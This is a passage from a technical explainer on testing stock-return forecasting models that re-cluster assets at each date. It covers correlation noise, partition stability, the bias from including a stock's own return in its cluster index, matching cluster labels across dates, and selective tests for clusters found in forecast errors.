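The plot also helps to check the Diebold–Mariano statistic's assumption that the expected loss difference is constant over time. If the line rises for ten years and then falls for ten, the expected difference has probably changed, even though the average may be close to zero. Diebold doubts the value of out-of-sample tests for choosing models, but thinks they are useful for finding out when and why one model forecasts better. He cites work by David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou, who argued that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

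A running total of pure noise is a random walk, which can drift in one direction for years and then turn, so almost any plot of one seems to contain periods in which the model "worked". If the researcher picks out such a period and tests only that, the p-value is meaningless, just as it is when the researcher chooses the start date after seeing the results. Recession dates are safer if the researcher decided to use them before looking at the plot.

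## Re-clustering at each date: the procedure and the data it needs

A model that groups assets has to estimate the groups as well as the coefficients. If the researcher recomputes the groups as the window moves, each round of the rolling test has these steps at the end of date t:

1. List the assets that are trading at t and have returns for the whole lookback.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of assets over the clustering lookback and convert it to a distance.
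3. Run the clustering algorithm, which assigns each asset to one of K clusters.
4. Average the returns of each cluster's members into a cluster index, or pool the members in one regression.
5. Estimate the loadings or slopes over the regression lookback, which can differ from the clustering lookback.
6. Score period t+1 with the partition and the coefficients held fixed, then start again at t+1.

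Algorithms number clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 3 may hold banks in May and oil companies in June. Joining May's cluster 3 to June's would give a series that is partly a bank index and partly an oil index, and a loading on it would be meaningless. The researcher therefore has to rebuild the whole history of each index from its current members.

### Pooling forecasts within clusters

In *Uncovering sparsity and heterogeneity in firm-level return predictability using machine learning*, Evgeniou, Guecioueur and Prieto (2021) used clusters to forecast the monthly returns of US companies. Their predictors were 101 characteristics of each company, such as age and profitability, and eight market-wide variables. For each test year from 2010 to 2015, they averaged each company's characteristics over the training data and ran k-means on the averages. Companies in the same cluster therefore have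 similar characteristics, but not necessarily similar returns. They chose the number of clusters, K, with a rule that compares distances within and between clusters, and K was always between two and four.

They compared a pooled model, with one set of coefficients for all companies, with a by-cluster model, which has a separate set for each cluster. A two-stage model fits the pooled regression first and then fits a regression in each cluster to the remaining errors. Most versions used a penalty on large coefficients, such as the Lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero. The out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero was:

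| Model | All companies | Largest 2,000 | Largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Lasso | 0.97% | 1.60% | 1.88% |
| By cluster, Lasso | 1.03% | 1.61% | 1.77% |
| Two-stage, Lasso | 1.05% | 1.61% | 1.78% |
| Pooled, no penalty | −4.81% | −8.23% | −8.86% |
| By cluster, no penalty | −61.38% | −20.92% | −30.86% |

Splitting the data among clusters made estimation noise much worse when the model was estimated without a penalty. With a penalty, clustering raised R² by 0.08 percentage points for the full set of companies and by almost nothing for the largest 2,000, and it lowered R² for the largest 1,000.

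Six test years are too few to establish a gain of 0.08 points. If the loss differences of two companies in the same month have a correlation of 0.05, a real gain of that size has an expected t-statistic of only about 0.5 over 72 months. Evgeniou and colleagues found that the by-cluster Lasso improved on the pooled one in each of the three stable clusters, at the 10% level or better. But they bootstrapped by resampling companies and kept the same 72 months in every sample, so their test doesn't account for shocks that hit many companies at once.

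Clustering also changed which companies they scored. A company that first appeared in the test year had no cluster, so they made no forecast for it. The pooled Lasso, which uses no clusters, had an R² of 0.71% in the test where they grouped companies by industry and 0.97% in the test restricted to clustered companies. That increase is about three times the gain from clustering. A fair comparison scores every model on the same companies, as they did within the clustered sample.

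Cong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mosaics of Predictability*, form clusters by how predictable returns are. They use a decision tree, which splits the data on one variable at a time, and choose the split that makes R² differ most between the two sides. With US stocks from 1973 to 2022, they found about 15 clusters, with R² between −0.02% and 12.09%. A search for the largest difference will find one even in noise, so this range probably exaggerates the true spread. They also report that the more predictable clusters remained more predictable in later data, which noise alone would not produce.

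### Cluster indices as risk factors

In *A cluster driven log-volatility factor model*, Verma, Buonocore and Di Matteo (2018) built cluster indices for 1,202 US stocks. They modelled daily volatility, but the same steps work for returns. They regressed each stock on a market index, clustered the residuals, and averaged them within each cluster to make its index. Then they regressed each stock's residual on all the cluster indices, with a penalty that can set unneeded loadings to zero.

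Removing the market's effect before clustering matters because the market moves nearly all stocks together, which hides the smaller differences between groups. Verma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that removing it makes clusters more stable. They found 29 clusters of between 5 and 172 stocks, and 26 of the clusters matched an industry. They used the full sample to form these clusters, so the clusters describe the whole period and could not have been used in a rolling test.

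Cluster indices also help when there are more stocks than days, which rules out an ordinary regression of one stock on all the others. *Lower spectrum of financial correlation matrices* (2026) deals with a similar problem by replacing the stocks in the S&P 500 with ten cluster portfolios. This makes the later calculations possible, but clusters formed in the same short window still depend on noisy correlations among all the stocks.

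### Re-clustering is part of the method

Re-clustering at every date is as legitimate as re-estimating a slope, provided the partition for date t uses only data up to t. The test then evaluates the whole procedure, in the sense of Giacomini and White, including the lookback windows, the distance measure, the clustering algorithm and the choice of K.

The result is harder to interpret, however. If the clustered model performs better, the clusters may have captured real groups of companies, but the improvement may also have come from extra factors or a better lookback. Random groups of stocks might have done as well. The clusters are also estimated, and a short lookback can make the estimates very poor.

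### How noisy a correlation is

The sample correlation between two unrelated series of n normally distributed returns has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 daily returns. 500 stocks form 124,750 pairs, so the largest errors are very large. The table shows the highest correlation to expect among 500 unrelated stocks.

The table also shows how noise affects a market that does have groups. Suppose the 500 stocks form 25 clusters of 20, with a true correlation of 0.3 within a cluster and zero between clusters. The last column gives the number of the 480 stocks outside a stock's cluster that will appear closer to it than a given member of its own cluster does.

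| Lookback (days) | Standard error for an unrelated pair | Highest correlation among 500 unrelated stocks | Outsiders that look closer than a true peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | about 0.8 | 80 |
| 60 | 0.13 | about 0.5 | 21 |
| 250 | 0.06 | about 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.04 | about 0.2 | 0 |

With 20 days of data, two unrelated stocks can look as closely related as two direct competitors. Days on which many stocks make large moves together add noise. A rank correlation replaces each return with its rank, so a few extreme days count for less. *CSTS* (2025), a benchmark of simulated non-normal series, reports that the average absolute error of a rank correlation is 0.109 for 20 observations, 0.065 for 60 and 0.042 for 200.

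Noise also makes it hard to choose K. One common method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which measures how much of the stocks' variance lies along one pattern of common movement. For N unrelated series over T days, almost no eigenvalue should exceed (1 + √(N/T))² (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2014, *Community detection for correlation matrices*). Researchers treat eigenvalues above this limit as real structure and may set K to their number. *On clustering financial time series* (Marti, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) reports only 26 such eigenvalues in ten years of data on 560 credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts against a borrower's default.

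For 500 stocks, the limit is 5.8 with 250 days of data and 36 with 20 days. *Gaussian Boson Sampling for Asset Clustering in Statistical Arbitrage Portfolios* (2026) reports that the rule finds between zero and two clusters when there are many stocks per day of data. This is because, in random matrix theory, a cluster of n stocks with a mutual correlation of ρ stands out from N stocks over T days only if (n − 1)ρ is greater than √(N/T). Among 500 stocks, a cluster with a ρ of 0.3 needs at least 18 stocks to stand out with a 20-day lookback, 11 with 60 days and 6 with 250 days.

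### How many days the clusters need

Marti, Andler and colleagues (*Clustering Financial Time Series*, 2016) simulated returns with known clusters and counted how often each algorithm recovered them. They modelled the 265 simulated assets on credit default swaps: 115 European contracts with high credit ratings, 100 with low ratings and 50 Japanese contracts. Each European group contained seven industry clusters with an internal correlation of 0.7, and the Japanese contracts had a correlation of 0.6 with one another. They drew 1,000 datasets for each series length from 10 to 500 days.

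Ward's method reliably recovered the clusters from about 250 days of data, while single and average linkage still made errors with 500. Single linkage probably suffers because it relies on the smallest of many noisy distances, which is often an error. Ordinary correlation worked best when returns were normally distributed and worst when they had fat tails, as real returns do. Marti and colleagues recommend Ward's method with rank correlation and a 250-day window for markets like the simulated one. In a separate simulation with two clusters, the number of days needed rose steeply when the correlation within clusters was 0.08 or less.

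Stocks probably need more than 250 days, because their groups are less distinct. *Longitudinal Market Structure Detection Using a Dynamic Modularity-Spectral Algorithm* (Wirth, Medda and Schröder, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.4 within sectors and 0.3 between them in a sample of S&P 500 stocks. Halving the gap between two correlations roughly quadruples the number of days needed to tell them apart. The simulated correlations also stay constant, whereas real ones can change within a year.

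On the other hand, the simulation counts a partition as wrong if even one of the 265 assets is misplaced, and a risk model can tolerate several such errors. Theory cannot yet replace simulation here. For 265 assets and ten years of data, the lower bound that Marti and colleagues derive for the probability of finding the right clusters is about −2,176, which is uninformative because a probability cannot be negative.

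Newer simulations do not settle how long the window should be. *Block-diagonal idiosyncratic covariance estimation in high-dimensional factor models for financial time series* (2024) simulates fat-tailed returns for 300 and 1,000 series, with higher internal correlations in small clusters than in large ones. It compares five linkage rules, but always on 250 days of data. A researcher can run a similar simulation with the planned window length and correlations estimated from the market being studied.

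### Measuring how much a partition changes

The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions by looking at pairs of assets. Let M be the number of all pairs, A the number that share a cluster in one partition, B the number that do so in the other, and S the number that do so in both. By chance, S would be about AB/M, so the index is

(S − AB/M) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/M)

Suppose six stocks form the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} in May, and {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} in June. Of the 15 pairs, 6 share a cluster in May, 7 in June and 4 in both months. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, and the average of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Only stock C has moved, but with six stocks a single move lowers the index a lot.

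In a larger market with many clusters of similar size, the index is about (1 − p)² if a share p of the assets moves to other clusters at random, so a value of 0.5 means that about 30% have moved. The researcher should also record the number of clusters and the size of the largest, because the index alone does not show whether assets changed places or whole clusters merged.

Wirth and colleagues re-clustered 462 stocks every month, using lookbacks of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The index of similarity between successive months' partitions fluctuated widely with the 3-month lookback. It was highest with the 24-month lookback, at times close to 1. But successive 24-month windows share 96% of their data, compared with two-thirds for 3-month windows, so the longer lookback would give more similar partitions even if the clusters were mostly noise. The algorithm also starts from the same sector labels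 every month, which probably makes successive partitions more alike. All 462 stocks have been in the S&P 500 since 2017, and this survivorship may also make the clusters look more stable.

An event can also change the partition long afterwards, when it leaves the rolling window. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, the number of clusters fell below ten for the shorter lookbacks. It rose again when that month left the window, a year later for the 12-month lookback. A model with these clusters would have changed its factors in spring 2021 even if nothing had happened then.

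Wirth and colleagues conclude that shorter lookbacks separate the clusters better, because the average correlation within clusters was about 0.6 with a 3-month lookback and 0.5 with a 24-month lookback. But they measured these correlations on the same days they used to form the clusters, which inflates them, especially for short lookbacks. A better measure would be the correlation within each cluster over the following month.

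Overlap is even greater in *Portfolio Optimization under Dynamic Rebalancing via Topological Data Analysis and News Sentiments* (2026), which uses 3-month windows that move forward three days at a time. The average index was between 0.71 and 0.81, which the paper describes as reasonably stable. If the index compares successive windows, those windows share about 95% of their data, yet the partitions changed as much as if 10% to 16% of the stocks had moved at random. That suggests the partition is sensitive to small changes in the data.

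Verma and colleagues ran a stronger test, because some of their 50 windows, each 1,600 days long, did not overlap. Most of the full-sample clusters reappeared in most windows. The exceptions were three clusters of industrial companies and one with only five stocks.

### A changed market or sampling noise

A partition can change because the market has changed or because the estimate is noisy, and any change is easy to explain after the fact. Wirth and colleagues interpret the fall in the number of clusters in March 2020 as a change of market regime. *FTSCommDetector* (2025) usually finds two clusters and treats increases to six or more as genuine regime changes. For the Japanese Nikkei 225 index, which usually has five or six clusters, it attributes both a fall to two and a rise to eight to exceptional market conditions. If both a rise and a fall count as evidence of a regime change, the number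 of clusters cannot show that noise is the cause.

Marti, Very and colleagues (2015), in *A proposal of a methodological framework with experimental guidelines*, isolate the noise in the clustering by clustering the odd and even trading days of the same period separately. Any change in the market affects both halves almost equally, so differences between the two partitions are mostly noise. They formed 16 clusters from more than 2,300 days of data on credit default swaps, with about 1,150 days in each half. The adjusted Rand index between the two partitions was only 0.46 with ordinary correlation and 0.71 with rank correlation. An index of 0.46 is what one would expect if about a third of the assets had changed clusters at random.

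These results are worse than the simulations' 250-day recommendation would suggest, perhaps partly because the researchers used a method related to average linkage rather than Ward's method. Their most stable distance, with an index of 0.90, also compares the distributions of the assets' price changes. It may therefore group assets partly by volatility, which is easy to estimate, so its greater stability does not show that the clusters better explain how returns move together.

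A bootstrap extends this idea to any window. The researcher draws days from the window at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the window, keeping the returns of all assets on each day together. The researcher then draws a second sample the same way, clusters both, and computes the index between the two partitions. Repeating this several hundred times gives a range of values that shows how much two partitions can differ when the market is the same. If the index between this year's partition and last year's lies inside that range, there is no evidence that the groups have changed.

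This bootstrap understates the noise, because every sample inherits the chance correlations of the original window. Shuffling avoids the problem:

1. Take two windows that do not overlap, such as the last 250 days and the 250 before them.
2. Deal the 500 days at random into two sets of 250, in blocks of a few days to preserve short-term dependence.
3. Cluster each set and compute the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions.
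4. Repeat several hundred times, and count how often the index is as low as the one between the actual windows.

Suppose the index between the two actual years is 0.45. If 30% of the shuffled pairs have an index of 0.45 or lower, an unchanged market could easily have produced the difference. If only 1% do, the market has probably changed, although the test does not show whether the change was in the groups or in the volatility that affects how accurately the researcher can estimate them.

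If noise explains most of the changes, the researcher can use a longer clustering lookback, re-cluster less often or combine several partitions. *When market boundaries weaken* (2026) takes the last approach, called consensus clustering, and derives one set of stable groups from every 30 successive correlation networks. Combining partitions reduces noise but, like a longer lookback, makes the groups slower to reflect real change.

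Some instability does little harm. MacMahon and Garlaschelli distinguish "hard" stocks, which stay in the core of a group, from "soft" ones, which alternate between groups. A company that is half bank and half insurer may switch clusters every month while the bank and insurance clusters stay almost the same. The two clusters' return indices then barely change, and the company's forecast changes only to the extent that those indices differ. Recording how often each stock moves to a different group of stocks shows whether low agreement between successive clusterings comes from a few such companies or from the whole market.

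## Artefacts that re-clustering adds to the error comparison

A partition that uses only past data can still distort a comparison of forecast errors through the way the model uses its clusters. A cluster index can appear to explain returns that have nothing in common, and clusters nearly always fit best in the window used to estimate them. Other errors arise when code assumes that a cluster number refers to the same cluster at every date, or when the researcher looks for clusters in the forecast errors and then tests them on the same errors.

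### An index that contains the return it explains

A risk model multiplies a stock's loading by the same-day return of its cluster index. That index is an average that normally includes the stock, so part of the fit comes from using the stock's return to explain itself.

We can calculate the size of this part for a cluster of n stocks whose returns are independent and have the same variance, σ². A good risk model should explain none of this variance. The cluster's index is the average of the n returns, so its variance is σ²/n. Its covariance with any one member is also σ²/n, because the member makes up 1/n of the average and is unrelated to the rest. The member's loading on the index is the covariance divided by the index's variance, which equals 1. The index therefore explains σ²/n, or 1/n of the member's variance.

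Adding this up over the n members gives σ², the variance of one stock, whatever the size of the cluster. With K clusters and N stocks, the model therefore explains K/N of the total variance. For 500 unrelated stocks, that is 2.2% with 11 clusters and 10% with 50.

Moving the test to the next day doesn't help, since the next day's index contains the next day's return. More data doesn't help either, because noise in the estimated loadings reduces the artefact by only about 1/W, or 0.4 percentage points with a 250-day window. Significance tests make matters worse because the effect recurs every day. With 500 unrelated stocks, 11 equal clusters, normally distributed returns and a 250-day window, the Diebold–Mariano statistic against a forecast of zero would be about 9 after 21 days.

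The loadings also look sensible whether or not the stocks have anything in common. The returns of a cluster's n members always add up to n times its index, so their estimated loadings average exactly 1 in any window.

Real stocks do move together, and then own-return inclusion can reverse the ranking of partitions. Suppose every pair of stocks in a cluster has a correlation of ρ. An index that includes the stock explains ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of its variance. An index of the other members explains ρ²(n − 1)/(1 + (n − 2)ρ). For ρ = 0.3:

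| Stocks in the cluster | Variance explained, stock included | Variance explained, stock left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 34% | 27% |
| 45 | 32% | 28% |
| 100 | 31% | 29% |

The true common factor explains 30% in every row. If the index includes the stock, small clusters look best, so a researcher who chooses K by test error will choose too many clusters. If the index excludes the stock, small clusters look worst, because an average of four other stocks is a noisy measure of the factor.

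When a model uses today's index to forecast a stock's return tomorrow, the index doesn't contain the return being forecast, so this problem doesn't arise. But the index does contain the stock's own return for today, so an apparent cluster effect may partly be the stock's tendency to reverse or continue its own moves.

### Volatile stocks in clusters of their own

When variances differ, the amount of variance the index explains depends on which stocks are in each cluster. The index explains σᵢ⁴/Σσ² of stock i's variance, where the sum runs over the cluster's members, so it removes Σσ⁴/Σσ² in total across the cluster. A volatile stock dominates its index and gets a large loading on it.

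Suppose 490 stocks have a daily volatility of 2% and ten have 8%, and all returns are independent. The total variance, in squared percentage points, is 490 × 4 + 10 × 64 = 2,600. Here are three ways of sorting the stocks into 11 clusters:

| Partition | Variance removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Each volatile stock alone, the other 490 together | 644 | 24.8% |
| One volatile stock in each of ten clusters of 45, and 50 calm stocks in the last | 204 | 7.8% |
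| All ten volatile stocks together, the other 490 in ten clusters of 49 | 104 | 4.0% |

The stocks here have no group structure, so no partition is better than another. The first partition still appears to explain a quarter of the variance, because ten of its indices are each the return of a single stock.

K-means on raw returns tends to put volatile stocks in clusters of their own, since a stock alone in a cluster is at distance zero from its centre. Rescaling each return series first, as the correlation distance does, removes this tendency. *Statistical Industry Classification* (2016), which builds industry groups from returns alone, also argues for normalising returns before clustering them. But rescaling doesn't guarantee balanced clusters. Single linkage often leaves a few stocks on their own, and if these are volatile, the partition is much like the one k-means produces from raw returns.

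Dividing each stock's squared errors by its variance stops the researcher from improving the score by isolating volatile stocks. The shares of variance explained for the stocks in each cluster then add up to 1, so every partition into 11 clusters explains 2.2% of the scaled variance. The researcher can still improve the score by adding clusters.

### Leaving the stock out

The direct fix is to give each stock an index of the other members of its cluster:

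index without stock i = (n × index − rᵢ)/(n − 1)

If a five-stock cluster gained 1% on average and one member gained 3%, that member's index is the average return of the other four, (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5%. The researcher has to use this index both to estimate the stock's loading and to score the next day's forecast. A stock alone in its cluster has no such index, so the model should use the market or a forecast of zero instead, and the researcher should report how many stocks this affects.

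Finance researchers who use published industry classifications have long left each company out of its own industry's average. Durnev, Morck and colleagues (2003), in *Does Greater Firm-Specific Return Variation Mean More or Less Informed Stock Pricing?*, measured how much of a US company's weekly return is left unexplained by market and industry returns. They excluded the company from both averages to avoid spurious correlations in industries with few firms. Otherwise, this unexplained part would have appeared small for companies in those industries.

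Excluding a company from its own industry index matters more when the index is weighted by market value. If returns are independent and have equal variance, an index that includes a company with weight w explains w²/Σw² of the variance of that company's returns. If one company makes up half of an industry and ten others make up 5% each, the index explains 91% of the variance of the largest company's returns, even though they are independent of the other ten companies' returns.

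Kaustia and Rantala (2013), in *Common Analyst–Based Method for Defining Peer Firms*, treat two companies as peers if they share more stock analysts than chance would produce. To compare ways of grouping companies, they regressed a company's characteristics on the averages for the rest of its group, a method they credit to Bhojraj, Lee and Oler. For the ratio of debt to market value, the adjusted R² was 22.2% with their groups and 13.5% with a widely used set of industries. Their groups did better in 172 of 180 such comparisons. They acknowledge that the smaller size of their groups may explain part of this, but their groups also did better than the most detailed standard classifications, whose groups are about as small.

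Group size still affects the comparison when each company is left out of its own peer portfolio. For each of over 3,000 companies, *Multi-Industry Simplex 2.0* (2024) compares a portfolio of its 50 nearest neighbours by a similarity score with a portfolio of its industry. Both exclude the company itself, and the paper measures each portfolio's correlation with the company over the following year. If all companies had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a company's correlation would be 0.54 with a portfolio of 50 peers and 0.49 with a portfolio of ten. The neighbour portfolio would therefore have a higher correlation than a small industry's, even if the neighbours were no better as peers. A fairer comparison would use the same number of stocks in both portfolios.

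The same exclusion applies to models without clusters. *NYSE Price Correlations Are Abitrageable Over Hours and Predictable Over Years* (2023) estimates each stock's hourly return from the returns of all the others in the same hour, and sets the weight of the stock's own return to zero. The paper calls this "prediction in a very limited sense", which fairly describes what any same-day R² measures.

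Including a company's own return in its group's average can also affect the clusters. *Dynamic Multi-Factor Clustering of Financial Networks* (2015) removes sector effects before clustering by regressing each company's return on its sector's average return. As described, that average includes the company. If a sector's n companies are equally volatile and equally correlated, subtracting their average leaves residuals with a pairwise correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for a sector of ten. This makes companies in the same sector look less alike, so hidden clusters that cut across sectors become a little too easy to find.

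### Choosing clusters and loadings in one window

Suppose the researcher leaves each stock out of its own index, uses the last 60 days both to cluster the stocks and to estimate the loadings, and scores the model on day 61. The test contains no look-ahead. But the algorithm grouped the stocks because they moved together over those 60 days, partly by chance, so the loadings include chance co-movement that should not be expected to continue.

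In the earlier example of 100 unrelated stocks, each stock's closest partner over 60 days had an estimated loading of about 0.3 and gave an R² of about 10% on those days. The true loading is zero, so on the next day the model adds 0.3 times an unrelated return to its estimate. This raises the squared error by about 10%, making the next day's R² about −10%. If the researcher had kept the partners but estimated the loadings on 60 other days, the next day's R² would have been only about −1.7%.

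The problem is smaller when stocks fall into real groups, but it remains. If a stock's true correlations with other stocks average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 60 days of data add a sampling error of about 0.12, then a measured correlation of 0.6 implies an expected true correlation of about 0.42. The clustering algorithm groups stocks with high measured correlations, so it systematically selects overestimates.

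Unlike own-return inclusion, this artefact makes the clustered model look worse on the next day. It makes the model look better only when the researcher reports the in-window fit or bases a decision on it. For instance, in-window fit will favour a larger K, and it will favour clusters over published industries because only the clusters were estimated from those returns.

One solution is to cluster on the older part of the window and estimate the loadings on the newer part, for example the first 250 and last 60 days of a 310-day window. This makes the loadings noisier and leaves the clusters 60 days out of date. Clustering on odd days and estimating on even days keeps both current, but it requires returns on successive days to be nearly independent. When the lookback is long and the groups are distinct, the selection effect is small, and losing data to either split may add more error than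 the split removes.

The other solution is to keep one window and report the error both in the window and on the next day. The next day's error is normally higher, even with published industries, because each estimated coefficient makes the in-window error too low and the next day's error too high. For a window of W days, the gap is about 2/W of the unexplained variance per coefficient, or 0.8% with 250 days. If the clustered model has the same number of coefficients but a much larger gap, the excess comes from choosing the clusters.

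Some studies estimate clusters or peer relations in one period and test them in a later one. *Stock Selection as a Problem in Phylogenetics* (2016) formed clusters of Australian shares from weekly returns in one period, then drew 1,000 simulated portfolios from different clusters and recorded their returns in the next. *Who Are a Firm's Economic Peers?* (2026) measures peer relations from news text in an earlier window. Some of its estimates use returns from 2023 to 2026 to set the model's parameters, but a separate test fits every parameter on 2018–2022 and evaluates the model on 2023–2026. Only the separate test shows how the model would have done on new data, and it covers only 100 large companies that survived the whole period.

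Choosing peers from data other than returns avoids the selection effect. *Search-Based Peer Firms* (Lee, Ma and Wang, 2014) used web traffic on EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, and treated companies as peers when the same person looked them up one after the other. These peers explained differences in later stock returns better than peers from a standard industry classification. Since returns played no part in choosing the peers, a good fit can't come from chance correlations in the estimation window.

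The data used to choose a company's peers can overlap with the outcome the peers are meant to explain, even when the two come from different sources. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) gives each company ten peers with a similar mix of news. Only 13.3% of these peers share the company's industry in one version, yet their average explains about 45% of the variation in operating income relative to assets, compared with 38.3% for industry peers. The news peers do worse than industry peers on other operating characteristics and on betas (loadings on the market). Headlines often report profits, so the news peers may match on profitability partly because the news used to choose them already included it.

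### Cluster numbers that change meaning

Rebuilding each index from its current members, as described earlier, prevents one kind of labelling error, but the model can still carry other variables from one date to the next by cluster number. For example, it might use last month's return of "cluster 3" as a signal, keep a separate intercept for each cluster, or choose each cluster's penalty from its past errors.

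Suppose a stock's expected return rises by 0.1% for every 1% that its cluster gained in the previous month. If the stored cluster number refers to the right group in only 40% of months, and to an unrelated group in the others, the estimated slope will be about 0.04 instead of 0.1. The signal will then explain only 16% (0.4²) of the variance it would explain if the numbers were always right. The researcher may conclude that clusters have no predictive value, when a coding error caused the weak result.

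Cluster labels can also acquire an accidental meaning. If a program numbers clusters by size, cluster 1 is always the largest group. Its intercept then measures something about large groups, and its error history does not describe any particular set of companies.

The usual remedy is to match clusters by their members. Suppose 11 stocks, A to K, formed two clusters in April, A–H and I–K. In May the algorithm returns F, G, H, I and J as cluster 1 and A–E and K as cluster 2. For each pair of clusters, we can count the shared stocks, or divide that count by the number of stocks in either cluster:

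| | April cluster 1 (A–H) | April cluster 2 (I–K) |
|---|---|---|
| May cluster 1 (F–J) | 3 shared, 0.30 | 2 shared, 0.33 |
| May cluster 2 (A–E, K) | 5 shared, 0.56 | 1 shared, 0.13 |

If each May cluster takes the name of the April cluster with which it shares the most stocks, both become cluster 1. The normalised overlap avoids this because it accounts for the large size of April's cluster 1. It renames May's cluster 2 "cluster 1" and May's cluster 1 "cluster 2". Another way is to choose the one-to-one matching under which the most stocks keep their cluster. Here that gives the same names, and 7 stocks keep their cluster instead of 4.

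An overlap of 0.33 links clusters only weakly, however. A sensible rule is to set a minimum overlap, such as 0.5, and give any cluster below it a new name and an empty history. In this example, only A–E and K would inherit a history.

Challet, Chicheportiche and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated lead-lag networks and inventory prediction in the foreign exchange market*, used both measures of overlap to track groups of currency traders who bought and sold in the same hours. They gave each group's name to the most similar group at the next date. With weekly re-clustering, the largest group stayed fairly stable in size, while the smallest groups kept merging and splitting.

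The adjusted Rand index between successive partitions averaged 0.83 to 0.91 for their datasets, so matching clusters was relatively easy. Successive windows probably shared most of their data, which raises the index, and many of the traders were computer programs following fixed rules. If partitions are as unstable as the odd-day and even-day clusters of Marti and colleagues, many matches will be arbitrary.

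The cluster a name refers to can also change gradually even when every match looks good. If a cluster replaces 10% of its members each week, its overlap with the previous week is 0.82, but after 20 weeks it may have only 12% of its original members. Matched names are therefore useful for plots and short histories. For anything used in a forecast, it is safer to store returns and errors by stock and average them over the cluster's current members.

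A researcher can check for labelling errors by renumbering the clusters at random at every date and running the test again. If any forecast changes, some part of the code depends on the cluster numbers.

### Clusters found in the forecast errors

An average loss difference can hide the fact that a model forecasts better for some assets and worse for others. One way to look for such groups is to cluster the assets on their loss differences. If the same errors are then used to test whether the model beats the benchmark in each group, an ordinary significance test will nearly always find a difference.

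Suppose two methods are equally accurate for each of 80 assets. The assets' average loss differences will still vary by chance, say with a standard deviation of s. K-means with two clusters, applied to these averages, will put roughly the higher half in one cluster and the lower half in the other. If the averages are normally distributed, the cluster means will be about +0.8s and −0.8s. If the clusters had been chosen in advance and the assets were independent, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of 0.22s. A test that uses this standard error will therefore find a gap of about 7 standard errors, even though the methods are equally accurate. A longer evaluation period doesn't help, because it reduces s and the gap in the same proportion.

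In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 series and two forecasting methods with equal expected accuracy for every series, using rolling windows of 60 periods and evaluation periods of 20 to 200. An ordinary test at the 5% level that treated the estimated clusters as known wrongly found a difference in accuracy in 82% to 100% of the simulations, and more often in longer evaluation periods.

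Their solution, called a selective test, is to compare the observed gap only with gaps that could have occurred in data that produce the same clusters:

1. Cluster the assets on their average loss differences, and measure the gap between two clusters in standard errors.
2. Shift the data so that the two clusters move closer together or further apart, leaving the rest of the variation in the data unchanged.
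3. Find all the gaps at which the whole procedure, including the choice of K, still returns the same clusters. The paper calculates this set exactly, which avoids trying many values.
4. Take the usual distribution of the gap under equal accuracy, restricted to that set. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one.

In the example, the two clusters touch, so moving them slightly closer together would make some assets switch clusters. Suppose the algorithm returns the same clusters only if the gap is above 6.8 standard errors, and the observed gap is 7.1. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about one in a trillion. The selective test gives 0.12, because it considers only gaps above 6.8, and about 12% of those would exceed 7.1 even if there were no true difference between the clusters.

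The method allows for errors that are correlated across assets and over time, as those of return models usually are. Akgün and colleagues test whether the methods being compared are equally accurate in every cluster by combining the p-values for all pairs of clusters with one for the overall average. In simulations, this test wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 4% to 6% of the time. A variant that tests all the clusters jointly did so up to 11% of the time when there were only 20 periods.

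Sample splitting is a simpler solution. The researcher clusters the assets on the first part of the evaluation period, leaves a short gap and tests those clusters on the rest. Akgün and colleagues clustered on the first 20%, and the error rate stayed between 4% and 7.4%. When the groups were stable, splitting found real differences more often than the selective test. In one setting with 200 periods and offsetting gains and losses, splitting detected the difference in 89% of simulations and the combined selective test in 18%. A modified estimate of the covariances between assets made the selective test much more powerful, but splitting was still better in this design.

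Clustering on one part of the sample and testing on the rest fails when the relative accuracy of the methods changes. Akgün and colleagues simulated a reversal halfway through the evaluation period, so that each method was better in one half but the two were equally accurate on average. With clustering on the first half and testing on the second, the split test rejected equality in up to 94.9% of cases. The combined selective test, which uses the whole period, rejected it in at most 7.6%. Clustering on only the first 20% lowered the split test's rejection rate to 5.5–7.8%, but only because the reversal then fell inside the test data and inflated the estimated variance.

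The 94.9% is an error only if the researcher wants to compare average accuracy since the start. The split test correctly detects that one method was better in the second half, which may matter more than the whole period to someone choosing a method for next month.

The theory behind the selective test treats the number of assets as fixed while the evaluation period grows, and the main simulations use 80 series, so it is uncertain how the test behaves with 500 stocks and ten years of monthly data. The test also assumes rolling windows of fixed length, not expanding ones. If every asset has its own loss difference and there are no groups, tests on individual assets are much more powerful than the selective test.

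Akgün and colleagues applied the tests to monthly exchange rates against the dollar. They compared 13 forecasting methods with an autoregression, which forecasts each currency's return from its previous return, for 86 currencies from March 2004 to December 2023. Every forecast used a 60-month rolling window, and they divided errors by each currency's volatility in that window. They also capped extreme returns at five standard deviations, because k-means would otherwise have put currencies with a large devaluation in clusters of their own, like the volatile stocks above.

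The ordinary test found differences between clusters for all 13 methods. The selective test rejected equal accuracy almost exclusively where average accuracy already differed overall. So most of the apparent clusters of skill were a single difference in accuracy that k-means had split up.

The clearest exception was a forecast of no change in the exchange rate. On average, its squared error was 0.298 higher than the autoregression's, in units of the window's variance. But for a cluster of 68 currencies, including the euro, the yen and sterling, its error was 0.036 lower. The autoregression's lead came from 18 other currencies, many of them managed by their governments to fall steadily against the dollar. The average return over the window captures such a trend, which the no-change forecast ignores. Nicaragua's currency alone, with a difference of 17.9, accounts for about 70% of the overall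 average.

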